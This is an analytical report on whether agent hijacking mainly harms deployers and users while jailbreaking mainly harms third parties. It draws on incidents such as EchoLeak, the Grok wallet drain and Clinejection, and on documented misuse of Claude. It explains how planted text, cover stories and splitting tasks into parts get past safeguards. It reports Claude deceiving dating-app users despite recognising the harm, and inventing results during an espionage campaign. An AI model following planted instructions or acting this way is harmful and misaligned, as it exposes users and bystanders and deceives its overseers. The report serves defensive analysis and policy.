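# Harms to deployers, users and third parties in AI security findings

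## Developers, deployers, users and third parties, and two kinds of attack

Security evaluations of AI models test what happens when somebody tries to make a model do harm. Governments, AI companies and academic groups run them, and their reports often list agent hijacking and jailbreaking together because both end with a model following instructions it should have ignored. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file, and an AI system that reads the material carries them out. In jailbreaking, the person using a model words a request so that the model gives help it should refuse. The two attacks harm different people, and who is harmed affects who will spend money on prevention and who can claim compensation.

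### The four roles

Suppose an accounting firm gives its staff an assistant that reads incoming email, drafts replies, looks things up in client files and sends messages on request. The firm buys access to the underlying language model from an AI company. That company is the developer, the organisation that trains a model and releases it or sells access to it. The firm is the deployer because it set up the model for use in its own business. A bookkeeper who asks the assistant to summarise the morning's email is a user. A third party is anyone harmed by the system who did not build, deploy or use it, such as a stranger who receives a fraudulent letter the assistant wrote, or a client whose tax records are in the firm's files. The assistant is an agent because it can act through tools, here the mailbox and the file store, as well as answer questions.

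One organisation can hold several of these roles. Google is both a developer and a deployer because it trains the Gemini models and runs the Gemini chatbot. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 recorded AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved. It classified the companies using the definitions in Article 3 of the EU AI Act, whose "provider" is roughly the developer here, and found that some had only provided a system, some had only deployed one, and some had done both. One public incident database wrongly lists the hackers who exploited a Meta system as its deployers, alongside Meta. Under the Act, a person who uses an AI system privately is not a deployer either.

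Sources also differ in what they mean by "third party". The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body, divides responsibility for securing agents among developers, deployers, users, suppliers of tools and "third party entities", meaning the merchants and websites that an agent deals with. NIST (2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "third party" for the person who plants the instructions in a hijacking. Below, that person is called an outsider or an attacker, and "third party" refers only to people who are harmed.

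### Who attacks, whose instructions give way, and who gets hurt

An unknown sender could hijack the accountants' assistant with an email containing hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker, an example the Frontier Model Forum also uses. The attacker is an outsider who never logs in. The bookkeeper asked only for a summary, but the assistant follows the attacker's instructions over the bookkeeper's and any rules the firm set. The bookkeeper and the firm are the most likely to be harmed.

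The term "hijacking" comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the body within NIST that evaluates AI models for the US government. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* defines it as inserting malicious instructions into data that an agent may take in, causing the agent to act in unintended, harmful ways.

A little notation shows why this is possible at all. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write an agent's choice of its next action as

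a_t ~ f( · | p, Tr_{t−1}, M_t )

where f is the model, p is the user's request, Tr_{t−1} is the running record of what the agent has done so far and what came back, and M_t is its stored memory. The model picks the next action, a_t, on the strength of all three together. The stranger's email enters through Tr, as the result of opening the mailbox, and nothing in the expression gives that text less authority than p. Developers can train a model to give it less, but they are adding a distinction that the technology lacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes this argument in NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, and suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy": a system with real authority that an outsider can trick into using it on the outsider's behalf.

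Now suppose the bookkeeper is the attacker. He wants letters that impersonate a bank, to send to pensioners. The model refuses, but he rewords the request until it complies. He has a valid login and is entitled to give the assistant tasks, but he has overridden the developer's rules about what the model may help with, and probably the firm's as well. The pensioners lose their savings, while the firm's files are untouched. NIST calls the aim of such an attack "misuse enablement", which means getting around technical restrictions, such as those meant to prevent outputs "that could cause harm to others".

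*SoK* (2026) presents *PIAtlas*, a system for classifying injection attacks, which ranks the sources of text that reach a model by how far the model should trust them. It gives full trust to instructions from the platform or provider, high trust to those from an application's developer or operator, medium trust to the user's message, and none to web pages, retrieved documents or tool outputs. On this scale, hijacking lets untrusted text override instructions from any trusted source, while jailbreaking lets the user override instructions from sources with more trust.

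An agent's actions often don't show which kind of attack has happened, or whether anything has gone wrong. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, argue this using two common test suites for hijacking, AgentDojo and WASP. For each of the 45 malicious tasks in them, one author wrote a scenario in which an honest user might want the same thing. For example, sending somebody's passport and bank details to an outside address is theft if a planted instruction caused it, but an ordinary errand if the user has hired an agency to arrange a visa. Some of the scenarios are strained (a $30,000 transfer in instalments of under $10,000 becomes a house deposit that has to fit under daily limits), and none were written independently of the paper, but a few weak examples don't defeat the argument. A hijacking is a problem because of where the request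 came from, even though the request itself may be ordinary, whereas in a jailbreak somebody entitled to use the system asks for something the model may not help anyone do, such as turning a pathogen into a weapon.

The sources are clearest about who attacks and least clear about who is harmed. NIST says only that the primary user is "in many cases" the victim of planted instructions. *Beware EviLLM* (2026), a paper about a different attack that leads models to write insecure code, notes that the victim of a jailbreak is often unclear. Test designers have had to decide whom a jailbreak could harm. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) test jailbreaks on eleven categories of hazard. Most of these, such as violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, hate and defamation, involve harm to someone other than the person typing, but suicide and self-harm is the clear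 exception.

### The trouble with "prompt injection"

Even careful authors distinguish the two kinds of attack differently. Many sources call hijacking "indirect prompt injection", and some use "prompt injection" for attacks by the user as well. The software developer Simon Willison complained in March 2024 that people said "prompt injection" when they were talking about jailbreaking (Willison, 2024). *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) still describes the two as often conflated.

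| Source | Instructions planted by an outsider | Attack by the user |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection | Direct prompting attack, a class that includes both direct prompt injection and jailbreaks |
| Frontier Model Forum | Indirect prompt injection | Direct prompt injection |
| Siu and colleagues | Indirect prompt injection | Direct prompt injection if the request breaks rules set for that system; jailbreaking if it is off limits in any context |

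Part of the difficulty is that the two terms are defined in different ways. *SoK* defines a jailbreak by its goal, which is to make a model produce what its safety training holds back, and an injection by its mechanism, in which an attacker's text overrides instructions that the model should trust. The categories overlap, but neither contains the other. For instance, an outsider can put jailbreak wording inside a planted email. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two often compound in practice.

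Firms use the label to set priorities. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software weaknesses, put prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications in August 2026, for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reported that recorded incidents were still relatively few. A firm that sees "prompt injection" at the top of such a list needs to know whether the threat comes from its incoming mail or its own staff.

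"Agent hijacking" will mean planted instructions from an outsider, "jailbreaking" will mean a user getting past a model's safeguards, and "prompt injection" will appear only where a source's wording matters. Neither of the first two terms fits well if the accountants put an assistant on their website and a client gets it to show another client's file. The attacker is a user, but the firm and the other client are harmed. NIST lists similar aims for direct attacks, including extracting private information and running the attacker's own queries on a company's database. This report will therefore keep the name "direct prompt injection" for that case.

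### Success rates, safeguards and open weights

Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. CAISI tried five hijacking tasks on an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024). The mildest was to send a harmless email to an untrusted address. The worst was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with a single attempt, and 80% with 25 attempts. Because such an average gives the harmless email and the ransom the same weight, CAISI recommends looking at each task separately. A jailbreak usually counts as successful if a human or automated judge finds the model's answer harmful by some written standard. Maple and colleagues warn that these rates are hard to compare across benchmarks because standards, prompts and judges all vary.

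Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. Developers train models to refuse certain requests. Developers and deployers can both add filters, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. They can also check identities, monitor accounts and ban people. Some of these methods also help against hijacking, but the harm a hijacked agent can do depends a good deal on what the deployer has connected to it. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the same planted instruction may achieve little against an assistant with narrow permissions but cause one with broad access to files and stored passwords to leak data.

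Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produced. Zhang and colleagues observe that the provider's refusal rules, terms of service and usage logs do not carry over to a downloaded copy, and they cite work that removed a model's safety training for less than $200. The developer also cannot patch copies that people already hold. If the accountants ran their assistant on downloaded weights, they would still be the deployer, but no AI company would be watching for abuse. A fraudster who runs the same model at home is a user with no deployer overseeing him.

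### The claim, and why one score can mislead

The claim to test is that hijacking mainly harms deployers and users, while jailbreaking mainly harms third parties. There are exceptions to both parts. Hijacking an agent with access to the accountants' inbox can expose their clients' records as well as their own, and a user in despair can talk a chatbot past its refusals and be the only one harmed. These exceptions don't refute the claim, because it is about where most of the harm falls. It would be false if hijacked agents mostly harmed outsiders, or if jailbreaks mostly harmed the companies and people who run the models.

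If the claim holds, a single "security" score hides who is at risk from each model. Suppose outsiders hijack agents built on model A in 5% of attempts and users jailbreak it in 45%, while the rates for model B are reversed. Both models average 25%. To protect their own files, the accountants should buy A, but the pensioners, who have no say in the choice, would much prefer that they buy B.

Some published results group hijacking and jailbreaking together. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which covers a 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer's models, gave separate figures for the two attacks but combined the models' security and censorship problems in one warning about risks to "application developers, consumers and U.S. national security". The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the two more clearly. Its brief on agent security covers attacks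 on agents deployed for a benign purpose, and treats the malicious use of agents for cyberattacks as a distinct risk.

Companies' own accounts of their risks show some of the same unevenness. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that would matter to an investor, and Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had named the type of risk behind each incident in their filings, either beforehand or in the next filing. They had done so for 67% of incidents involving system failures, a group that includes security vulnerabilities, but for only 2% of those involving harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Companies do not seem to disclose only the risks that hurt them, since the figure for fraud and scams, where the loss falls on the people deceived, was 58%, and cyberattacks and weapons were among the best-covered types. The neglect is almost total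 for harms spread across society, but looks much milder where a jailbreak leaves identifiable victims.

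## How a hijacked agent causes loss, and to whom

The accountants' assistant can read the firm's mail, open client files and send messages. A stranger who hijacks it can do much of what the bookkeeper can do, without stealing a password. The firm and the bookkeeper are the obvious victims, but other people can be harmed too, because much of what the assistant can access belongs to them.

### From planted text to loss

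The attacker starts by putting text where an agent will probably read it. For an office assistant, this can be an email or a calendar invitation. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of 21 incidents and studies, describes a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise that let an attacker extract data just by sharing a document or an invitation. Agents that browse the web can encounter planted text on any page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) gathered about 15,300 injected strings from live websites, including one hidden passage that appeared on 11 domains. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. These findings show that people are attempting such attacks, but a count of planted strings can't show how many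 agents followed them.

The agent then reads the text while doing something its user asked for. The stranger's email reaches the model alongside the user's request, and nothing built in gives the email less authority. In a conventional database, a programmer can mark a customer's name as data, and the database will never run it as a command. A language model has to infer from wording and context whether a sentence is information to report or an instruction to follow, and the attacker chooses the wording. Training and filters make models less likely to get this wrong, but CAISI found that attacks written for a particular model succeed far more often than those already in circulation.

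Next, the agent acts with the user's permissions, so the mail server handles its message like any other from the bookkeeper's account. The attacker usually gains information or a change to some system. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 199 incidents, first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, in which an agent's action through a tool caused harm or served an attacker. In 76 of them, researchers demonstrated prompt injection on a product already in use. Private data leaked in 44 of those demonstrations, and the agent changed a system without authorisation in 27.

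Some changes a hijacked agent makes lead to much larger losses. CAISI tested whether planted text could make an agent download and run a program from an untrusted address, and it often could. An attacker whose program is running on the user's computer no longer needs the agent and can carry out an ordinary cyberattack.

### Why permissions set the size of the loss

Practitioners use a rule of thumb called the "lethal trifecta" to judge when an agent is likely to leak private data, according to the Frontier Model Forum. The danger is greatest when one agent has access to private data, reads content from strangers and can communicate with the outside world. The accountants' assistant meets all three conditions. If the firm allowed it to send mail only to approved addresses, a planted instruction could still mislead it, but the attacker would find it much harder to get the client files out.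 The rule covers only stolen information, and an agent that can pay invoices or delete folders can do a lot of damage without leaking anything.

Narrow permissions can make an agent less useful, for example by stopping an accountant's assistant from writing to a new client. Wang and colleagues give some idea of how large this effect can be. They rebuilt 96 of their incidents as offline simulations, some with an attacker and some without, and ran five current models through them. When a simulated user had to approve the agent's actions, and approved only those the task called for, no model caused harm. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna finished its task in only 7 of 27 of these sessions, compared with 94 of 234 with no defence. Software that tracked where each piece of data came from also prevented all harm and let most tasks finish, although two of the models sometimes failed once the researchers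 adapted the attacks to the software.

Both of these defences sit outside the model, so they still work when it follows planted instructions. Telling the model to distrust outside text, or labelling that text, did less to protect the two models that followed such instructions most readily.

### What deployers and users lose

A deployer can lose money that the agent controls, or the use of its systems. It then has to pay to investigate, notify the people affected and repair the damage, and some customers may leave. A user can lose passwords, private messages or money from a personal account. One action often harms both. For example, if the agent forwards a login code meant for a firm's bookkeeper, it lets the attacker log in to the firm's systems as the bookkeeper.

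The best-known case of exposed data is EchoLeak, a flaw that the security company Aim Security discovered in 2025 in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's mail and documents. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, the attacker needed no account at the organisation and only had to email an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could read the attacker's email along with the relevant material and produce an answer that made the employee's own software send private data to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

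EchoLeak caused no known loss, but it put at risk whatever the employee was allowed to read, which in most offices goes well beyond the employee's own correspondence. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports both scores, and that Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own service and knew of no attack on a customer.

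The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's research agent when connected to a user's Gmail account. It worked every time in the researchers' controlled tests. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, not the victim's computer, so an employer monitoring its own machines and network might have had no trace of the theft. Such an employer can't tell whose information was taken and may not know that a theft occurred.

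OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) records that in May 2026 an attacker moved 3 billion DRB cryptocurrency tokens, then worth $150,000 to $200,000, out of a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankr, a service whose bot carries out cryptocurrency transactions on command, provided the wallet. The attacker sent Grok a coded message on the social network X, and Bankr's bot treated Grok's output as an order to send the tokens.

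This case doesn't fit the definition of hijacking neatly, because the attacker spoke to Grok directly, as any user of X can. But Bankr's bot, much like the accountants' assistant, acted on text that a stranger had arranged for it to read. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* attributes the loss to the surrounding system, which gave a model's output too much authority. On that account, Grok could have been doing ordinary chatbot work, and the loss came from what Bankr had connected to it.

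The owner of the money is hard to identify. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled it. About 80% of the funds came back to Bankr, and the rest was in dispute. The AI Incident Database lists holders of the token among those allegedly harmed. If the theft pushed down the token's price, they were third parties who suffered a real loss, but otherwise the damage was to the wallet and the companies connected to it, as the claim predicts.

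### Clients, contacts and people downstream

Much of the private data a business holds is about other people, so an attacker who steals records from an accounting firm also harms the firm's clients. ForcedLeak, a demonstrated attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, targeted customer records. *The Promptware Kill Chain* notes that an attacker could buy a lapsed web address that the system still trusted for $5 and have the records sent there. The survey also lists an attack on the assistant in Notion, a workplace document tool, that exposed personnel data. After such a theft, the firm pays for lawyers and notification letters, but a fraudster can use its clients' or employees' details, possibly for years.

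A hijacked agent can also harm people who correspond with the user. One of CAISI's test tasks was for a hijacked agent to look up everyone the user was due to meet and send each of them a personalised email with a link, supposedly to meeting notes, that an attacker could control. Such an email comes from a real colleague's account and mentions a real meeting, so checking the sender is little help. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* cites an earlier finding that agents running on DeepSeek's models were easier to trick into sending phishing emails than those running on leading US models. These were all tests, and nobody received the emails.

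Hijacking an agent that helps maintain software could harm the software's users, as the case of Cline shows. Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about 5 million installations. In December 2025 its maintainers set up an agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort bug reports, which anybody with a GitHub account can file. They also let the agent run commands on the machine where it worked. In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan reported that an attacker could plant an instruction in a bug report and, after several more steps, obtain the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Khan thought the agent needed only to read files and use a few GitHub functions to do its job.

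Khan reported this to Cline on January 1, 2026, tried several more times to reach the company, and went public on February 9. Cline removed the agent the same day and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong one and left an exposed credential working. On February 17, someone used that credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool.

The consequences were mild. The altered version of Cline installed OpenClaw, a legitimate agent program that users had not asked for, and GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) lists no other change. Likhith (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity, reported about 4,000 downloads in roughly eight hours. A researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) judged the overall impact to be low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service. An attacker could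 have used the same access to steal passwords from thousands of programmers' computers.

It is also not certain that the agent was hijacked. The Hacker News reports that the attack followed the route Khan described, but Khan could not confirm this. He found signs that somebody had tampered with Cline's release process in late January and early February, and called the bug-sorting agent the most obvious way in. A hijacking is the most likely explanation, and the unauthorised release is beyond dispute.

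The programmers who downloaded the altered version were Cline's customers, but they had never used the agent that sorted its bug reports, so they were third parties to that agent. Cline also had losses. It had to replace credentials, audit every release from a seven-week period, and admit to Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

The case with the most victims falls just outside the definition. For about six weeks from mid-April 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support assistant to send a reset code to their own email address. This week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reported that Meta notified at least 20,225 people. The attackers could have read these people's private messages, contact details and dates of birth. Some attackers wanted the account names themselves. Krebs on Security (2026) relayed the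 hackers' claim that the short names they had seized could be resold for more than half a million dollars, and SecurityWeek wrote that many high-profile accounts had reportedly been sold.

The attackers typed their requests directly to Meta's assistant rather than planting text for it to find, much like the client on the accountants' website who asks for another client's file, so the nearest label is direct prompt injection. Meta said that the assistant had worked as intended and that, because of a bug elsewhere, the email address was not checked against the account. Whatever the cause, the people who lost their accounts were not the ones talking to the assistant. An agent that can reset passwords could cause them the same loss after reading a planted instruction.

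These cases suggest that the claim is roughly right about money and working systems but too optimistic about data. A deployer that holds other people's records, or publishes software that other people install, can easily pass on more harm than it suffers. The outsiders are all connected to the deployer or the user, as clients, correspondents or customers. The attacker reaches them through the agent's permissions, so a deployer that narrows those permissions to protect itself will usually protect them as well.

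### Attacks that spread between agents

That protection is weaker if one hijacked agent can hijack the next. Researchers demonstrated this in 2024 with an attack called Morris II, in which an email makes an AI assistant steal data and then send the same email to the user's contacts, whose assistants may do the same. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes the attack as a laboratory demonstration and reports that nobody has observed it outside the laboratory.

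Later experiments removed some of the limits on earlier attacks. An email assistant hijacked by one message may be harmless again once it moves on to other work. In *AgentWorm* (2026), the attack persists because the hijacked agent saves the attacker's instruction in the files it loads at the start of every session, where the model treats it as authoritative. The agent then passes the instruction on in its messages to other agents. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) demonstrates an attack that spreads between agents built on different software without any human action.

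Who is harmed depends largely on whether the attack spreads from one agent to another. Suppose the accountants' assistant infects the assistant of a law firm they write to. The second assistant acts with the law firm's permissions, which the accountants did not set and cannot narrow. The law firm is both a deployer whose agent has been hijacked and a third party to the accountants' decision to run a poorly protected agent. If such attacks became common, the loss from one firm's carelessness would depend little on how much access that firm had given its own agent.

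### How much real loss is on record

Hijacked agents have caused very little loss so far. Wang and colleagues catalogued 199 incidents, of which 72 caused real-world harm. Only 2 of those 72 were prompt injections, and 62 involved no attacker. In a typical case, an agent deleted the wrong database while doing what somebody had asked. Prompt injection is much more common in researchers' demonstrations, accounting for 76 out of 89. Press coverage follows the demonstrations. For example, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July.

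Language models did most of the labelling in this catalogue, but labelling errors can't explain such a wide gap. When another model labelled the 72 real-world cases again without seeing the first labels, it agreed on whether there had been an attacker in 66 of them. A more serious worry is that the catalogue contains only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. People notice a deleted database within minutes, but they may never discover that a mailbox was copied, particularly if the data leaves by a route like ShadowLeak's. The true share of hijackings is therefore probably higher than 2 in 72, though nobody knows by how much.

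Newer models also seem to resist many of the published attacks. Wang and colleagues tested five current models against rebuilt versions of twelve known exploits on commercial products, including EchoLeak, and harm followed in 2 of 180 sessions. The planted text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, so in many cases the model received the instruction but did not carry it out. Their version of EchoLeak failed against every model they tried, old or new, and they could reproduce the Grok transfer only with an older and much weaker model.

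Some of this resistance came from gaps in the simulations. The researchers reran eight of the exploits after supplying, for some of them, product details that the original reports had left out. Each current model then reproduced between zero and four of the eight, and the older GPT-4.1-mini reproduced five.

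## How a jailbroken model causes loss, and to whom

A hijacked agent can do damage as soon as it follows a planted instruction, because it already has access to somebody's mail, files or money, whereas a jailbroken chatbot has only produced an answer. Once the accountants' bookkeeper has his letter impersonating a bank, he still has to find names and addresses, send the letters, get someone to believe one and collect the money before any pensioner loses anything.

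### The steps from request to victim

Misuse harms somebody only if a person who wants to do harm asks a model for help, the model's safeguards fail or aren't triggered, the help is good enough to use, and the person acts on it and succeeds against a victim. A safeguard failure alone therefore doesn't cause a loss. *Beware EviLLM* gives this dependence on other factors as a reason the effect of jailbreaks on third parties is hard to evaluate.

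A weapons cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket, according to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's account of misuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the cell hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. It then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and the cell asked Claude why within hours.

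A jailbroken model can cause loss more directly when it acts as an agent. An attacker who connects it to hacking tools can have it carry out much of the attack as well as advise on it. Most of the computer intrusions described below worked this way.

### What the model adds

Even when every step succeeds, some of the harm might have happened anyway. A model's counterfactual contribution is the harm that would not have happened without it:

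C(m) = H(A ∪ {m}) − H(A)

Here m is the model, A is everything else the attacker could have used, including other models, and H is the expected harm. Suppose the bookkeeper could write 200 convincing letters a month by hand and 1,000 with the firm's assistant, and one pensioner in a hundred pays. The assistant then accounts for eight of his ten victims. If he could have written 800 letters with a free open-weight model, the assistant's contribution falls to two. If a rival company also sells an equally good model, the formula gives both companies' models a contribution of zero, because he could have switched from one to the other. Removing both would still spare two people. A developer can therefore truthfully report that its own model made no difference, even when the industry's models together caused much of the harm.

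Anthropic defines "uplift" as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI" and judges it by speed, scale and depth. These judgments are investigators' estimates, because nobody can rerun a crime without the model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found no evidence that the company's models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities, and OpenAI described attackers as bolting AI onto "old playbooks to move faster". Anthropic's 2026 cases also relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. The uplift from AI need not be small in such cases, because a criminal who can attack thirty companies in the time that one used to take will probably find more victims.

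### Documented misuse

In 2025 one criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into organisations and steal their data. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), this potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to ask for, and the demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic did not publish what, if anything, the victims paid. The patients, employees and donors named in the records were also at risk, and one plan Claude drew up proposed extorting major donors individually.

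Later that year, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code for espionage. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as when it reported passwords that did not work, so the group had to check all its results.

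The 2026 cases are larger. Anthropic describes several criminals whom it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In a separate espionage operation that Anthropic connected to Russia, attackers stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

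A lone French-speaking activist tried to break into 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and succeeded with at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including people's political opinions, then used Claude to build a search engine, published on the dark web, that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement.

Unlike the victims, Anthropic could see what these attackers asked its models for. But it only has records from its own models, it chose the cases it considered most notable, and it has an interest in showing that it catches abuse. The number of records stolen is also a poor guide to loss, because a stolen passenger record may lead to fraud years later or cause no harm at all.

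The FBI's 2025 crime report listed 22,364 complaints from victims of AI-related scams, with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That is about 4% of the $20.877 billion in total reported losses given in SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). Victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, so the true figure may well be higher.

The $893 million includes losses that may not have involved jailbreaking. The FBI's examples include fake profiles, cloned voices and forged identity documents, and scammers can make many of these with tools that have no refusals to bypass. The total also counts each loss in full, regardless of how much AI contributed. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, mentions a mother who paid $15,000 after scammers imitated her daughter with a deepfake. She might have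 paid without the deepfake, as some parents have after an ordinary phone call.

### Tricked, worn down or simply willing

The attackers in the two intrusion campaigns of 2025 jailbroke Claude in the ordinary sense, by lying about their purpose to get it to do something it should have refused. The spies told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences, and the extortionist kept a similar cover story in a file that Claude Code read at the start of its work.

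Other users split a prohibited project into parts that the model would help with. An Iranian user building malware to spy on people inside Iran made ten plainly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. Anthropic found that Claude's safeguards worked less well when the same user broke the work into smaller tasks that each looked like normal web development. OpenAI saw the same pattern with Russian-speaking criminals, who could not get malware by asking for it directly but could get components for it. It is debatable whether this counts as jailbreaking, since the model may have been right to answer each request taken alone, but a safeguard that judges one message at a time will not reliably stop it.

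Some of the most widespread misuse required no jailbreak. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these characters chatted with at least 25,000 real people, who believed that everyone on the app was human and had to buy coins to keep chatting. The studio's instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-playing product, and Claude stayed in character in effectively every conversation that Anthropic sampled. In a few, its reasoning identified the harm, including harm to people who had disclosed a serious illness, but it continued. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar scheme in Cambodia, where a fake dating agency targeted young men in Indonesia.

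North Koreans who got remote programming jobs under false identities also had little need to get past a refusal. Anthropic classified 61% of their activity as building the visible parts of websites and 26% as general programming, which an honest employee might also ask Claude to help with. The fraud was in who did the job and where the salary went. Anthropic believes the money went to North Korea's weapons programmes.

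A model immune to every known jailbreak could still have helped both the dating apps and the North Korean programmers. To catch them, a developer needs information about the account, such as who is paying and what the work is for. Jailbreak resistance measures protection against one part of misuse, and the available records don't show how large that part is.

### Losses to users and deployers

Self-harm is the most serious exception to the claim that jailbreaks mainly harm third parties. A user can say that a question about suicide is research for a novel and get an answer the safeguards should have withheld. Families have sued AI companies over users' suicides.

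Deployers can suffer losses when attackers steal their access to a model. A company's software normally connects to a hosted model with an API key, which works like a password. The ShinyHunters suspects stole such keys from the companies they broke into, and used one for about three weeks to attack others, including a French retail chain. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen keys. The key's owner pays for the computing, and the attack appears to come from the owner's account.

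One Russian-speaking group obtained its keys by hijacking an AI company's automated testing system. It planted instructions in material the system would read, and the system handed over the keys it held. The group used them to continue its attacks on that company and on unrelated third parties. It then tried similar techniques on about thirty AI companies in four days. Anthropic reports that the group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

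Users can also turn a deployer's chatbot against the deployer. In December 2023, a visitor to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealer in California, told its chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. The visitor then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted. No sale followed, and the dealer's loss was mostly embarrassment. This was direct prompt injection, though people often call it a jailbreak. The visitor got the chatbot to break only the dealer's own rules, and selling a car is not something a model should refuse in every setting.

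The dating apps are the hardest to fit into the four roles. The studio was the deployer, and it profited by deceiving 25,000 of its own users. The apps show that a deployer's interests and its users' can be directly opposed, but they are not evidence against the claim, since nobody jailbroke anything.

In the cases that involved getting past safeguards, most of the people exposed were third parties. The patients, donors and employees in the extortionist's files had no part in deciding to offer or use Claude. The organisations that held their data may well have deployed AI systems of their own, but that had nothing to do with the attacks on them.

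### Open-weight models and removable safeguards

A person who downloads an open-weight model avoids the filters and account checks of a hosted one. The model is still trained to refuse some requests, but Rescorla explains that the user can reverse this with further training and little loss of the model's abilities. "Uncensored" versions of popular models are already widely available, and a person who downloads one does not need a jailbreak.

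Resistance to jailbreak prompts is only one barrier, and an attacker with access to a model's weights can bypass it. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request but almost none once they applied a jailbreak. One of the prompts that worked had been written for the previous version and was already public. DeepSeek could try to block that prompt on its own service, but not on downloaded copies.

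*Beware EviLLM* describes an underground market in chatbots for crime, such as WormGPT. Some sellers send jailbreak prompts to a public model on the customer's behalf. Others train or host a model without safeguards, which tends to cost more but works more reliably.

An attacker who avoids hosted models still has to buy or rent hardware, and gets a somewhat weaker model. Rescorla estimates that the best Chinese models, which include the leading open-weight ones, have historically been about six months to a year behind the best American ones, though some recent ones come closer on certain tasks. In the notation above, the open models belong to A, so a refusal by a hosted model can prevent only the harm that depends on its greater ability. Each stronger open release narrows that gap until the hosted models improve again. A laboratory can also narrow it by training its own model on Claude's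 answers, which Anthropic warns transfers much of Claude's ability without its safeguards.

### Refusals and downstream defences

Rescorla concludes that policy should concentrate on what attackers do with a model's help. Safeguards on hosted models are "modestly effective", but sophisticated and well-funded attackers will use open models. Governments can still act at the later steps of an attack by restricting the materials for chemical weapons, helping hospitals and utilities repair their software, and supporting ways to prove that a caller or a video is genuine.

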